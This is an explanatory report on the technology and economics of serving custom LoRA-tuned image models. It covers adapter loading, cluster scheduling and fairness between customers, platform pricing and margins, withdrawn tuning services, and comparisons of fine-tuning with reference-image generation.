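Generating several customers' pictures in one batch would not save much time. On all three types of processor that Li and colleagues tried, doubling the batch size roughly doubled the time, because a single picture already keeps a fast processor fully occupied. Language-model services can gain a lot by batching requests for different adapters, but an image service mostly has to handle them one at a time, so the speed of swapping adapters matters more.

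### Loading the adapter while the picture takes shape

SwiftDiffusion also hides most of the adapter's loading time. It starts generating the image with the base model while the adapter loads, then adds the adapter's corrections to the weights and finishes the remaining steps. On average, a 456-megabyte adapter was in place at step 11 of 50.

An adapter that arrives too late has little influence on the picture, so the system stops at a chosen step k to wait for it. To find k, Li and colleagues generated the same picture with and without the adapter and compared the two unfinished versions after each step. They suggest setting k at the step where the similarity falls below a threshold such as 0.99 (1 means that the two versions, treated as lists of numbers, point in the same direction). In their example, this happened after step 20. Together with the faster patching, the method reduced the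 delay from adapters to 0.23 seconds.

Late loading changes the pictures somewhat. Li and colleagues measured how far each set of images was from the ordinary method's output, using a standard measure on which lower is closer. For a paper-cut style, late loading scored 0.53 and leaving the adapter out scored 2.71. For two photographic styles combined, the scores were 0.78 and 1.27, a much smaller gap. Viewers did not seem to mind the change, accepting 70% of the pictures from either method in a test with 75 people and more than 1,200 judgements.

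These adapters were all for styles, which mostly affect colour and texture, and those take shape late in the process. A shoe adapter also has to get the shape right. If it misses the first ten of 50 steps, roughly the noisiest fifth of the process, it could well get the proportions wrong, like the boot in Soboleva's tests. It might also copy less of the studio background. Measuring k separately for each adapter should catch the problem, but a shoe adapter would then probably get a lower k, which leaves less time for loading. Models that need only a few steps also leave little time for loading.

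SwiftDiffusion was up to 7.8 times as fast as the systems it was compared with. It reached that speed on pictures with several add-ons, partly by using more processors for each picture. The number of pictures per processor rose by at most 1.6 times, and it fell for pictures without add-ons. Customers notice the shorter wait, but the platform's costs depend more on the number of pictures per processor.

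### Can the platform predict which adapters it will need?

An adapter that is already in the processor's memory doesn't need to be loaded. Whether a platform can keep the right adapters there depends on how its customers use them, and the best public evidence on this comes from Alibaba.

Li and colleagues examined more than 500,000 requests made to two online-retail services over 20 days in May and June 2024. Over 95% of the requests used at least one adapter. The services had 6,908 and 7,463 different adapters, and so many were used only occasionally that a larger cache of recently used adapters hardly reduced loading. The more requests a machine received, the more different adapters it needed. By contrast, five ControlNets accounted for 98% of all ControlNet use in one service, so it makes sense to keep those loaded.

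*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from a different Alibaba image service in November and December 2024. Only 22.3% of the 68,195 records involved an adapter, and only 874 adapters appeared. Use was more concentrated: the 44 most popular adapters made up 53.5% of all uses, while the median adapter appeared five times. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the top 50 in memory permanently, which would cover 55.9% of uses. They assume that each adapter takes up a few megabytes, so the memory needed would be negligible. But Li and colleagues measured one SDXL adapter at 341 megabytes, and fifty of that size would need about 17 gigabytes. Keeping them loaded could still be worthwhile on a processor with memory to spare.

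The study mainly examines which adapters people use together. Only 1.6% of the records had more than one adapter. Of the 37,401 possible pairs among the 274 adapters that appeared at least ten times, just 68 appeared together three times or more. In 90.6% of the requests with several adapters, people mostly used all of those adapters with the same base model. This is not very surprising, because a request runs on one base model and adapters rarely work with another.

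When requests did combine adapters, the pairs were often common ones. Zhang and colleagues used 80% of the multi-adapter requests to list each adapter's three most frequent partners. These lists covered 79.5% of the pairs in the other 20% of requests, and lists of ten partners covered 94.3%. A platform could therefore load the likely partner in advance. But the records had no dates, so the researchers split them at random and did not test whether earlier requests predict later ones. About half of the ten most popular base models also changed within 12 hours, which suggests that any such list soon goes out of date.

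In the same study, requests with one adapter took 66.1% longer than those without, 39.2 seconds compared with 23.6. The study attributes most of this difference to loading and merging the adapter. Loading took 4.4 seconds on average, less than a third of the 15.6-second difference. Some of the rest may arise because people who use adapters also choose slower models or larger images.

None of this helps much with private adapters. Only the shoe company requests the adapter for its shoe, so that adapter will not be among the top 50, and no other adapter is often requested with it unless the company adds a public style. The company's own behaviour is probably a better guide. Someone who has just asked for one catalogue picture is likely to want another, and if the platform sends both requests to the same machine, it only has to load the adapter once.

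### Sharing models across many machines

SwiftDiffusion speeds up the generation of individual images. Two systems from 2026, by overlapping teams at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, handle a whole cluster of machines and bursts of traffic.

Both begin with the same inefficiency, which is that the usual software treats the text encoder, base model, decoder and any ControlNets as one unit. When the base model cannot keep up with demand, the platform has to start another copy of the whole set. Yang and colleagues found that the set is often 1.7 to 4 times the size of the base model.

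The LegoDiffusion system runs each model separately and can add copies of one without copying the others. When a request is ready for its next stage, the scheduler groups it with other waiting requests that need the same model, even if they come from different users. For each free processor, it then adds up the time needed to fetch the data, load the model and do the work, and chooses the processor with the lowest total. A model already in memory needs no loading time, so requests tend to go to copies that are already running. If several processors are free, the scheduler may split the work on one picture between them. It also rejects any request predicted to miss its deadline.

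*ServerlessT2I* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for platforms where customers upload their own complete workflows, including the choice of models and add-ons. An earlier record from Alibaba contained 31,133 different workflows in 20 days. Keeping them all loaded is impossible, but Jiang and colleagues noticed that generating images keeps a processor's computing units busy and leaves much of its memory free. The median job in their cluster used 16 gigabytes of memory, on processors that typically have 80 to 141.

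ServerlessT2I uses the free memory to keep the first layers of many models ready. When a request arrives, those layers start work while the rest of the model comes in from the machine's ordinary memory. For a model with L equal layers, of which L_e are already in place, the time for the first pass is

T = max[L × t_comp, (L − L_e) × t_load + t_comp]

where t_comp is the time to run one layer and t_load the time to load one. The left-hand term is the time when the processor never has to wait. The right-hand term is the time until the last missing layer has arrived and run. Loading causes no delay as long as the right-hand term is not the larger one.

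The main network of FLUX.1-dev takes 3.2 times as long to load as to run once. If it had 50 equal layers, 35 of them, or 70%, would have to be in memory before the run starts. Keeping only the first layers in memory can therefore mean keeping most of the model, which limits how much memory the method saves. When memory runs short, the system removes layers from the least recently used models, starting with the last layers so that the first ones remain.

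In their tests, the two groups counted a request as on time if it finished within a fixed multiple of the time it would take on an otherwise idle machine, and they aimed for 90% of requests to be on time.

| | LegoDiffusion | ServerlessT2I |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Alibaba production record | Production record from March 2026 |
| Hardware | 8 to 32 H800 processors | Up to 32 H800 processors |
| Workflows | 12, with and without ControlNets | 5 plain ones, then 20 including ControlNets and LoRA adapters |
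| Deadline | 2 times the undisturbed time | 3 times the undisturbed time |
| Request rate | Up to 3 times as high | Up to 2 times as high |
| Processors needed | As few as a third | As few as a third |
| Burstiness tolerated | Up to 8 times as high | Up to 2 times as high |

The columns can't be compared directly because the traffic, deadlines and competing systems differ, and the gains shown are best cases. For plain workflows, ServerlessT2I needed only 8 processors, while the strongest competitor needed 24. With adapters and ControlNets included, ServerlessT2I served 98% of requests on time with 16 processors, and the strongest competitor again needed 24 to pass 90%. This second result, a saving of a third of the processors instead of two thirds, is more relevant to a fine-tuning platform.

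LegoDiffusion's main tests did not include LoRA adapters. Yang and colleagues measured adapter swapping and late loading separately, and found that late loading reduced the delay from 0.5 to 0.05 seconds, but they did not run the cluster with thousands of private adapters. The results also need careful reading because the system refuses some requests. In one overloaded test, refusals raised the share of requests finished on time from 0.4% to 44%, which means more than half were still refused or late.

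Jiang and colleagues left out the part of the cold start spent fetching a container from remote storage, which they say can add seconds or even minutes. Their results therefore apply to machines that already have the software, not to the first start of a newly uploaded container.

### Keeping customers apart

On a shared machine, the same processor may handle images of the shoe company's unreleased product and a competitor's. Access rules are the most visible protection. On Replicate, only the customer's account or, for an organisation, its members can see a private model, and nobody else can see the pictures unless the customer shares them. The one-hour deletion rule covers only the API, so pictures made on the website stay there until someone deletes them.

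Separate machines protect customers' models better than shared ones. Most private models on Replicate run on dedicated hardware with their own queue, but fast-starting fine-tuned models run on a shared pool of machines. There, the platform's software has to check that each request may use the adapter it names, and remove the previous customer's adapter before generating the next image. If it left that adapter in place, one company's product could appear in another's images. In the services that Li and colleagues studied, more than a second passed between consecutive requests to a machine, which was long enough to remove an adapter. However, the serving papers measure speed and fairness, and do not test whether one customer could access another's data.

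Customers can also slow each other down by using too much processor time. In the cluster that Jiang and colleagues studied, tens of thousands of requests could pile up at busy times, and for some major customers up to 10% of requests had to wait. A limit on requests per minute is a poor remedy because it can delay a customer's requests while processors stand idle. It also treats all requests alike, even though in their tests FLUX.1-dev took ten times as long as Stable Diffusion 3 to generate a picture.

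ServerlessT2I counts each customer's processor time instead, including loading and data transfer. At each scheduling decision, it chooses among customers whose total is within a set margin of the lowest, balancing how long each request has waited against how much work is left. Customers who return after a break start from the lowest current total, so they cannot gain priority by staying away. For any two customers who always have work ready, the difference in processor time over any period is at most 2 × (margin + longest single task). With a margin of 10 seconds and tasks of up to 1 second, the limit is 22 seconds.

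A small margin is fairer but makes the cluster less efficient, because the program has fewer requests to choose from. In a test with two customers on eight processors, 62% of requests finished on time with a margin of zero and 84% with a margin of 20.

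## What customers pay and what the service costs to supply

At 2026 list prices, the shoe company pays a dollar or two for one training run and a few cents for each of its two hundred catalogue pictures, or roughly $6 to $10 in total. Whether a platform profits from such small jobs depends mainly on how busy its processors are and how many pictures customers order after training.

### Five ways to sell a custom model

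Astria, the service that Tirosh tried in 2022, still charges for each training run and each image. In March 2026, it charged $1.80 to train a model based on Qwen, an image model from Alibaba, and 2.3 cents per image. It stored the finished model free for 30 days, then charged 50 cents a month. Four months of paid storage cost more than a new training run, so a company that makes one catalogue a year would spend less by keeping the photographs and training a new model each time.

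Adobe sells Firefly Custom Models as part of a subscription that includes generative credits. Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ* compares these credits to tokens that customers can spend on AI features in Photoshop, Illustrator and other programs. In November 2026, Adobe charged 500 credits to train a model on 10 to 30 pictures and 20 credits for each image generated with it. Customers who run out can buy more credits or wait for the monthly reset. Customers can't retrain a finished model, so if it gets a detail wrong, such as the sole of a shoe, a second attempt takes another 500 credits. Large companies can buy an enterprise version, and under its 2026 terms Adobe sells them training runs and storage for a set number of models.

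In 2022, Lensa charged users $3.99 for fifty finished portraits. The price included training a model, which users never worked with directly. At Astria's March 2026 prices, training and fifty images would have cost $2.95. An app that paid those prices and charged what Lensa did would have about a dollar left from each sale for the app store's fee, advertising and all other expenses.

Amazon offered tuning in its cloud, AWS, where a company may already keep its data and pay for other computing. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas now supports fine-tuning* (April 7, 2025) announced that customers could train Amazon's image model on their own pictures and run the result on "provisioned throughput", meaning capacity reserved for them. Reserved capacity suits a retailer that needs pictures every day better than a company that needs two hundred in one week.

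The most expensive arrangement is custom work with engineers. In Firefly Foundry, Adobe sends machine-learning scientists and engineers to develop a private model with a client's creative and marketing teams. There is no price list. According to Forrester's *Adobe's Firefly Foundry Reveals A Creative Technology Split Screen* (2025), the price depends on the scope of the project, the number of experts and the timeline. In June 2026, Adobe (2026) named Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks, as a customer. Its model is based on Imagineering's own design catalogue, and Imagineering's designers were due to start using the model soon.

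### Which managed offers still exist

Amazon, Google, Adobe and Black Forest Labs have let customers tune the companies' own image models. By November 2026, only Adobe still offered this as a self-service product.

Black Forest Labs was the first to withdraw its fine-tuning service. The company had launched it on January 16, 2025, for its strongest models, whose weights customers could not download (Black Forest Labs, 2025). According to its *Release notes*, the service ended on October 31, 2025, with no migration path. The company also shut down the endpoints that ran customers' finished models, so customers lost them as well as the ability to train more. The beta it opened later runs only adapters that customers have trained themselves.

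Google announced its withdrawal that same October, in the October 14, 2025 entry of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. It planned to remove subject and style tuning from Imagen, its image model, on December 31. It recommended Gemini 2.5 Flash Image instead, describing it as suitable for most jobs that had required fine-tuning. (The next section examines when reference images can replace fine-tuning.) On March 24, 2026, Google also deprecated the ordinary Imagen 3 and 4 endpoints and advised customers to move to the Gemini model before June 30.

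Amazon offered fine-tuning for Nova Canvas for less than eighteen months. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model entered its "legacy" phase on March 30, 2026, when Amazon stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for it. Customers could keep using models they had already tuned until September 30, 2026, after which requests failed. Before then, anyone who made no requests for 15 days risked losing access, a hard condition for a company that needs pictures only before a launch.

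eWeek's *Adobe Firefly Expands Image and Video Generation With Custom AI Models* (2026) reported the public beta of Adobe's Custom Models in March 2026, and the product was still in beta in November. Paid individual plans and some team plans include it where it is available, and the enterprise version is a separate product.

These closures do not show that tuning lost money. Google said a newer model made most tuning unnecessary, and Black Forest Labs gave no reason in its notice. Amazon's tuning ended because the company retired the base model, and eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Amazon was cutting back several Nova models to focus on a new frontier model.

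All three companies had been tuning models that customers could not run anywhere else. A Firefly custom model carries the same risk because it runs only on Adobe's servers, but the shoe company could move its FLUX adapter to another platform.

### What the price lists show

The companies' own pages give these prices:

| Service and base model | Date of prices | Training | One image | Images for the price of one training |
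|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astria, FLUX | September 2025 | $1.50 per 300 steps | 2.9 cents | 52 |
| Astria, Qwen | March 2026 | $1.80 per 300 steps | 2.3 cents | 78 |
| Replicate, FLUX | August 2026 (training), November 2026 (images) | $0.0122 a second, or $1.46 for two minutes | 2.5 cents | 59 |
| fal, Z-Image Turbo | November 2026 | $2.26 per 1,000 steps | 3.9 cents | 58 |
| Adobe Firefly | November 2026 | 500 credits | 20 credits | 25 |

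The image prices for fal and those in Replicate's *Pricing* are for the base model without an adapter. An image made with an adapter may cost a different amount, and Replicate bills it by running time. The training time of under two minutes comes from *Fine-tune FLUX.1 with your own images*, a post by deepfates on Replicate's blog that also puts the cost of a run at under $2.

The last column shows how soon a customer's spending on images overtakes the training fee. If the shoe company generates 200 images, they make up 72% of its bill at Astria's 2026 prices, 77% at Replicate, 78% at fal and 89% at Adobe. In practice the share would be higher, because getting 200 usable images takes more than 200 attempts. A customer who generates only ten images spends most of the money on training.

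Between Astria's two price lists, six months apart, the training fee rose by 20% and the price of an image fell by 20%. The newer images are larger, at 1328 by 1328 pixels instead of 1024 by 1024, so the price per pixel fell by more than half. Part of this may reflect the change of base model from FLUX to Qwen. Both lists set a minimum card payment of $5. In March 2026, a customer who paid the minimum and trained one model had $3.20 left, enough for 139 images.

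Training prices vary much more than the table suggests. Segmind, another platform, estimates on an undated price list that 1,000 FLUX steps cost about $8 on an Nvidia H100 processor and about $5 on the cheaper L40S. Its H100 rate works out at $15.48 an hour, nearly three times the $5.49 that Replicate lists for the same type of processor. The difference may cover training software, support or idle machines, or it may be profit.

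### The margin on one training run

What a platform earns from one customer, before salaries and other overheads, is

M = F − (t × g) / u + n × (p − k)

- F is the training fee.
- t is the processor time that the training takes, in hours.
- g is what an hour of processor time costs the platform.
- u is the share of that paid-for time in which the processor is working for customers.
- n is the number of images the customer buys.
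- p is the price of an image, and k is what it costs to make.

Take Astria's fee of $1.80 and assume 15 minutes of training on a processor that costs $2.50 an hour and stands idle half the time. The training uses 62.5 cents' worth of processor time. The platform has to pay for an equal amount of idle time, so the run costs $1.25 and leaves 55 cents. Only the fee in this example comes from a price list. The other inputs are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to the one about idle time:

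| Share of time idle | Cost of the run | Left from the $1.80 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.63 | $1.17 |
| 25% | $0.83 | $0.97 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $0.55 |
| 75% | $2.50 | −$0.70 |
| 90% | $6.25 | −$4.45 |

The platform breaks even when its processors are idle about 65% of the time. A small platform with a few customers in one time zone could easily have more idle time than that, and a large one that fills quiet hours with other work should have less.

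The assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour is plausible, though rates change with supply. Alibaba's Z-Image team used $2 an hour for an H800 when it calculated its own training bill. The assumed training time of 15 minutes is close to Replicate's figure of two minutes on eight processors, which is equivalent to 16 minutes on one. It is optimistic compared with Segmind's estimate of about 32 minutes for 1,000 steps on a single H100. In Latent Space's *A Technical History of Generative Media* (2025), a podcast interview, fal's head of engineering put training at under 30 seconds but did not mention how many processors that takes.

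Astria's own margin is harder to estimate. It could have made $1.10 or lost $1.70 on each $1.50 FLUX run in September 2025, depending on how long the run took. Its price list describes the product as "300 steps - 1200 effective steps", which probably means that each step processes four pictures. If only the 300 steps count and Astria was as fast as Replicate, a run took about 5 minutes. If the work equals 1,200 ordinary steps and Astria ran at Segmind's speed, it took about 38 minutes. If a processor costs $2.50 an hour and is idle half the time, the shorter run costs 40 cents and the longer one $3.20.

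Replicate bills by the second, which removes part of this risk because the customer pays for the extra time if a job runs slowly. The platform still bears the cost of idle time. A processor that costs it $2.50 an hour and brings in $5.49 per hour of use has to be busy 46% of the time to cover its cost. At Segmind's rate, it would have to be busy only 16% of the time.

A platform can also charge customers directly for idle time, as Replicate does for most private models. At the list price, keeping one H100 on for a 30-day month costs $3,953, while 200 pictures from the public FLUX model cost $5. Very few small companies would pay $3,953 a month to avoid a cold start, so the cheap service depends on the shared machines described in the previous section, where Replicate pays for the idle time.

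When demand is higher than capacity, idle time almost disappears, but training takes processor time away from other paying customers. This can happen even at a large platform such as fal, whose chief executive, Burkay Gur, said it could not serve all its customers in summer 2026 and had to limit their requests. If another customer would have paid Replicate's rate of $5.49 an hour, 15 minutes of training costs the platform $1.37 in lost sales, slightly more than in the example with half the time idle. A busy platform therefore has little reason to lower the price of training.

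### Do the images earn the money?

Price lists alone don't establish where the profit in this business comes from, because they don't include what it costs to make an image. They do fit the common account that training is a cheap entry product and the profit comes from the images customers order afterwards.

Generating an image with an older model costs very little. Li and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds on an H800 to generate an SDXL image, plus 0.23 seconds for the adapter. At $2.50 an hour, that comes to 0.2 cents, or 0.4 cents if the processor is idle half the time. Newer models are larger. Modular, which sells inference to developers, advertises FLUX.2 images from 0.9 cents on an AMD processor and 1.1 cents on an Nvidia one, including the fee to Black Forest Labs for commercial use. These are selling prices, so Modular's own cost is presumably lower. If we cautiously estimate k, the cost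 of generating an image, at 1.1 cents, a platform that charges 2.3 cents makes 1.2 cents on each image.

At that margin, the platform has to sell a customer 46 images to match the 55 cents it earns from training. It earns $2.40 on the shoe company's 200 images, or 81% of the total profit of $2.95. If a customer makes only 20 images, the platform earns 24 cents on them, and most of its profit comes from training.

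So the claim depends on how many images people make with a custom model, and no platform publishes that number for private adapters. The two Alibaba studies in the previous section give some idea. In Li and colleagues' records, each adapter was used about 33 times in 20 days on average, a rate that would pass 46 within a month. The median adapter in Zhang and colleagues' study appeared only five times. Both studies counted requests, and one request can produce several images (Astria's default in 2025 was eight). They also included adapters that many people share, unlike private ones. Still, if private adapters follow a similar pattern, most customers order few images after training, and a minority of heavy users account for most of the image revenue.

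The little evidence on total sales also suggests that training fees bring in little revenue. The page for Replicate's older FLUX trainer, *ostris/flux-dev-lora-trainer*, showed 744,000 runs by August 2025. If each was a training run at $1.85, the price Replicate once quoted as typical, they brought in about $1.4 million in total. Replicate had other trainers, including the faster one, but even several times that amount would be modest for a company selling access to thousands of models.

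Black Forest Labs has most clearly chosen to earn its money from images rather than training. It stopped selling training and later began running adapters that its customers train elsewhere. During the beta, it charged the same for an adapted image as for an ordinary one. At the launch of FLUX.2 klein, that price started at 1.4 cents for the small version and 1.5 cents for the larger. The company earns nothing from the training and avoids its costs, including support for customers whose first attempt fails. It presumably expects selling images to be worthwhile on its own.

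Relying on image sales is also risky, because customers can take an open-model adapter to a cheaper supplier. Modular accepts adapters trained elsewhere. A platform that loses money on training to attract customers may then lose their image sales to a competitor. Adobe does not have this problem. The shoe company would probably not move its adapter to save two dollars on two hundred pictures, but a business that makes a million pictures a year might.

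Competition and better software can also reduce revenue while use grows. In First Round Review's *The pivot that paid off*, fal's co-founder Gorkem Yurtseven described the summer of 2024, when no important new image model appeared. Customers were making more pictures with older models, but those models kept getting cheaper to run, and fal's revenue stayed at around $2 million a year. After the release of FLUX, a new base model, fal's revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million within the first month, according to Latent Space's interview.

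Adapters can extend the life of an old model, though. In the same interview, the head of engineering said many customers still used SDXL with their own adapters in 2025 because it was good enough, fast and cheap. Such customers are valuable to a platform because they paid for training once and keep ordering images that cost very little to make.

The claim seems right for customers who need many images for a catalogue, but wrong for people who try the service once. It does not apply to selfie apps like Lensa, where one payment had to cover both the training and the portraits.

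### fal's valuation and the sale of Replicate

*AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 3, 2026 that fal, one such platform, had raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $16 billion, twice its value in April. Bessemer Venture Partners led the round, and Nvidia also invested. Tech.eu's *Fal doubles valuation to $16B after $1.3B Series F* (2026) puts the total for this round and the previous one at $1.65 billion. An unnamed person familiar with the company said that its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $800 million earlier in 2026, which would make the valuation 20 times revenue. fal has 185 employees and plans to spend the money on more staff and computing power.

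fal has not published how much of this revenue comes from fine-tuning, and much of it has nothing to do with custom image models. In February 2025, video accounted for 18% of revenue, and by the time of the Latent Space interview later that year it was more than half. When the hosts asked how much use of adapters there was, the answer was "a lot" but not a majority. Someone mentioned 30%, but the transcript leaves unclear who it was and whether it was more than an example. In any case, the question was about use, and a customer who runs an old model with an adapter may pay much less per request than one who makes videos.

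At $2.26 a run, based on its price list, fal would have to sell about 3.5 million training runs a year to earn 1% of $800 million. That is nearly five times the total number of runs on Replicate's older trainer by August 2025. Images made with adapters could bring in far more than training fees, but fal gives no revenue figure for either.

The sale of Replicate provides even less information. On November 17, 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy the company and expected to complete the purchase within two months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare acquires AI deployment startup Replicate* (2025), the companies did not disclose the financial terms, and Replicate had previously raised more than $23 million. Cloudflare said that Replicate had made fine-tuning, among other things, easier for developers, but gave no revenue for it. The announcement emphasized Replicate's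 catalogue and staff more than fine-tuning.

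## When reference images can replace fine-tuning

The shoe company may not need a custom model, because many current models can draw the shoe from reference images without training. For two hundred pictures, the two methods differ in price by about $21 at most, which is a small sum for a product launch. The choice therefore depends mostly on which method draws the shoe more accurately.

### How a model draws a shoe it has never seen

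*FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the paper on a Black Forest Labs model of that name, describes a simple design. The autoencoder compresses the reference image into tokens, and these join the tokens for the prompt and the unfinished picture in one long sequence. In each layer of the transformer, every token gathers information from all the others:

new content of token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and aᵢⱼ is its weight for token i. The weights for each token i add up to 1. A patch that is becoming the toe of the shoe can draw mostly on the toe in the photograph and copy its colour and stitching.

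The model maker trains this ability once, with the usual noise-removal task but with reference tokens in the sequence. After that, every customer uses the same weights. If f is the network and y stands for the reference images, the two methods differ like this:

- With reference images: prediction = f(z_t, t, c, y; W₀)
- With an adapter: prediction = f(z_t, t, c; W₀ + (α/r)BA)

In the first line, everything specific to the shoe is in y, so the company has to send y again with the next request. In the second line, that information is in A and B, and the company only needs to send a prompt containing the trigger word.

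If a designer changes the laces the day before the launch, the company can swap one reference photograph, but it would have to retrain an adapter. Training can use all fifteen photographs, but Google Cloud allows only up to 14 reference images in a prompt and Black Forest Labs up to ten, so the company would have to leave out at least one.

Reference images also add computing time to every picture. FLUX.2 klein compresses a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels into 4,096 tokens. Three references of the same size raise the total to 16,384 tokens and require sixteen times as many comparisons between tokens, unless the platform shrinks the references or reuses earlier results. *RefCompose* (2026) avoids most of this growth by placing all the references on a single canvas, so memory use stays about the same however many there are.

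Some methods fall between the two. *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward* (2026) trains a separate network that takes a few reference images and predicts the weights of a style adapter, so the customer gets an adapter without a training run. *Follow the Mean* (2026) leaves FLUX.2 klein unchanged. At each step, it compares the unfinished picture with a bank of references and nudges it towards their average, giving the closest references the most weight.

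### The break-even number of images

A customer who trains a model pays the fee F once and then p_tuned for each image. A customer who uses reference images pays only p_ref for each image. The two bills are equal when F + N × p_tuned = N × p_ref, which gives

N = F / (p_ref − p_tuned)

Astria charges $1.80 for training and 2.3 cents for each image from the tuned model. Assuming an image made from references costs 4 cents, N is $1.80 / $0.017, or about 106 images. The shoe company's two hundred pictures would cost $6.40 with training and $8.00 with reference images.

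Four cents was a realistic price in 2025, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image now ready for production with new aspect ratios* listed 3.9 cents. Prices now vary much more, partly because some companies charge for each reference image:

- For FLUX 3.1 Image, released on December 3, 2026, Black Forest Labs charges 1.5 cents in fast mode and 3 cents in quality mode. Both prices include the reference images.
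- Prodia, which sells inference, charges 0.3 cents for a one-megapixel picture from the smaller FLUX.2 klein, plus 0.1 cents per reference.
- Segmind's *Flux 2 Pro Pricing* lists 3.75 cents for the first megapixel and 1.875 cents for each reference.
- On Google's developer forum, a reply to David's *Pricing of nano banana?* quotes 13.4 cents per picture and 0.11 cents per reference for one of the company's Nano Banana image models.

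With three reference images per request, the break-even numbers against Astria's tuned model are:

| Model used with references | Price per image | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | 4.0 cents | 106 |
| FLUX.2 klein at Prodia | 0.6 cents | none |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast mode | 1.5 cents | none |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, quality mode | 3.0 cents | 257 |
| FLUX.2 Pro at Segmind | 9.4 cents | 25 |
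| Nano Banana at the forum price | 13.7 cents | 16 |

At Segmind, the three reference images cost more than the generated image. OpenAI also charges for reference images. GPT Image 2.6 costs $8 per million tokens for image input and $30 per million for image output.

Astria's 2.3-cent image is larger than most of the others compared here, which makes tuning look a little worse than it is. The result is similar at equal size. In April 2026, Astria charged $1.50 for FLUX training and 2.875 cents for a one-megapixel image. At those prices, tuning breaks even with FLUX 3.1's quality mode at 1,200 images and still never breaks even with fast mode.

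If an image made from references costs no more than one from a tuned model, the customer can't recover the training fee through the price per image. Tuning is then worth the fee only if it gives better pictures or more control. Better pictures can save money because fewer are rejected. If each picture costs p and a share s of them is usable, each usable picture costs p/s. Suppose, using invented shares, that 90% of the tuned pictures are usable but only half of those from FLUX 3.1's fast mode. A usable picture then costs 2.6 cents with tuning and 3 cents without, and the savings cover the training fee after about 405 usable pictures.

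Someone also has to check every picture. At $20 an hour and ten seconds per picture, checking costs 5.6 cents, more than generating the picture. Including this cost lowers the break-even number from 405 to about 33, so a modest difference in quality can matter much more than the listed prices.

### The argument that tuning will disappear

Segmind's *LoRA training for Consistent character is dead*, a 2025 blog post by a company that also sells LoRA training, makes the case for reference images. Spelled out in full, the argument that they will end demand for per-customer tuning needs five premises:

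1. A few reference images reproduce a subject or style as well as an adapter does.
2. A usable picture costs no more.
3. The customer avoids the work and waiting that training involves.
4. The customer can switch to a better model as soon as it comes out, while an adapter is tied to its base model.
5. The customer needs nothing else that only training can provide.

Using reference images clearly saves time. Segmind reports that generating a picture from three photographs takes 15 to 20 seconds. In August 2026 Astria, which built its business on training, added a note to Gulani's *Fine-Tuning FLUX.1 on Astria* (2024) saying that many uses no longer require a trained LoRA, because customers can create a reference instantly from a handful of images. Astria's feature log, *Changes*, shows the same shift. The company added several training options for FLUX around the start of 2025, but since August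 2025 it has mostly added other companies' image and video models, many of which accept references.

Being able to switch models is also a real advantage, especially since many of the best models are closed and customers cannot train adapters for them. The premise about cost now holds at some suppliers, if rejection rates are similar.

The first premise is the weak one, and Segmind does little to support it. Its post gives Nano Banana a consistency score of 95–98% and LoRA 87–96%, without explaining how the scores were measured. It also puts the cost of a LoRA picture at more than $1, which at Astria's prices is true only if a customer trains a model and then makes a single picture.

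### Tests of likeness

Research papers from 2025 disagreed about whether fine-tuning or reference images reproduced a subject better. *Stencil* (2025) said that fine-tuning tends to give the strongest likeness but needs so much computation that it becomes hard to use with large models. *FreeLoRA* (2025) found its own per-subject tuning about level with UNO, the best method that needs no training for each subject. *Negative-Guided Subject Fidelity Optimization for Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Generation* (2025) reported that its method beat per-subject tuning, including DreamBooth on FLUX, without any training on the test subjects. Because each paper's own method did well in its own tests, these results show at most that reference images had become competitive with fine-tuning.

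*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) is the largest comparison of current products. It compares three approaches across about 300 people: closed models with reference images, open models with a LoRA for each person, and Phota, which trains a profile of a person once and can then use it with different models. All three researchers work at Phota Labs, which sells Phota.

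A face-recognition network scored likeness by comparing each generated face with the average of the person's photographs. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 2 with Phota | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana 2 with Phota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Single edits | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| After four edits in a row | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

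Likeness fell with repeated edits because each edit started from the slightly wrong face the last one had produced. It was also lower for small faces. For faces less than a tenth of the picture's height, GPT Image 2 scored 0.56 and Nano Banana 2 0.49, compared with 0.7 or slightly more for large faces.

The LoRAs generally made the person more recognisable, but the results varied between people and tasks, and the pictures were often less realistic or matched the instructions less closely. When a picture included several people, likeness fell most sharply for the LoRAs, which had to share the same base model. The shoe and the jacket had the same problem.

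The comparison is unfair to reference images because, for new pictures, the closed models received a single photograph of the person, while the LoRAs and Phota learned from the whole set. The score measured likeness to the average of that same set. The LoRAs may also have been at a disadvantage, since Ren and colleagues trained two of the three kinds on fal with its default settings. In a separate blind test, people who knew the subjects preferred Phota in about 1,000 comparisons, but these covered only ten subjects.

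The results suggest that better models alone will not make training unnecessary. According to invideo's *Phota AI* (2026), training a profile costs $1.49 to $2.90 and takes 5 to 50 photographs, so the customer still pays a fee per subject. But the profile works with closed models and remains usable after a change of model, which removes one of the main drawbacks of an adapter.

Shoes may be easier to reproduce than faces, because small errors matter less to a casual viewer, or harder, because a logo has to be exactly right. We can't tell which from the face scores. Whitford (2026), in *Which AI Image Generator Has the Best Character Consistency?*, ran three small tests with a reference photograph of a character. FLUX.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash did best, followed by GPT Image 2 and Runway Gen-4. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice between reference images and fine-tuning.

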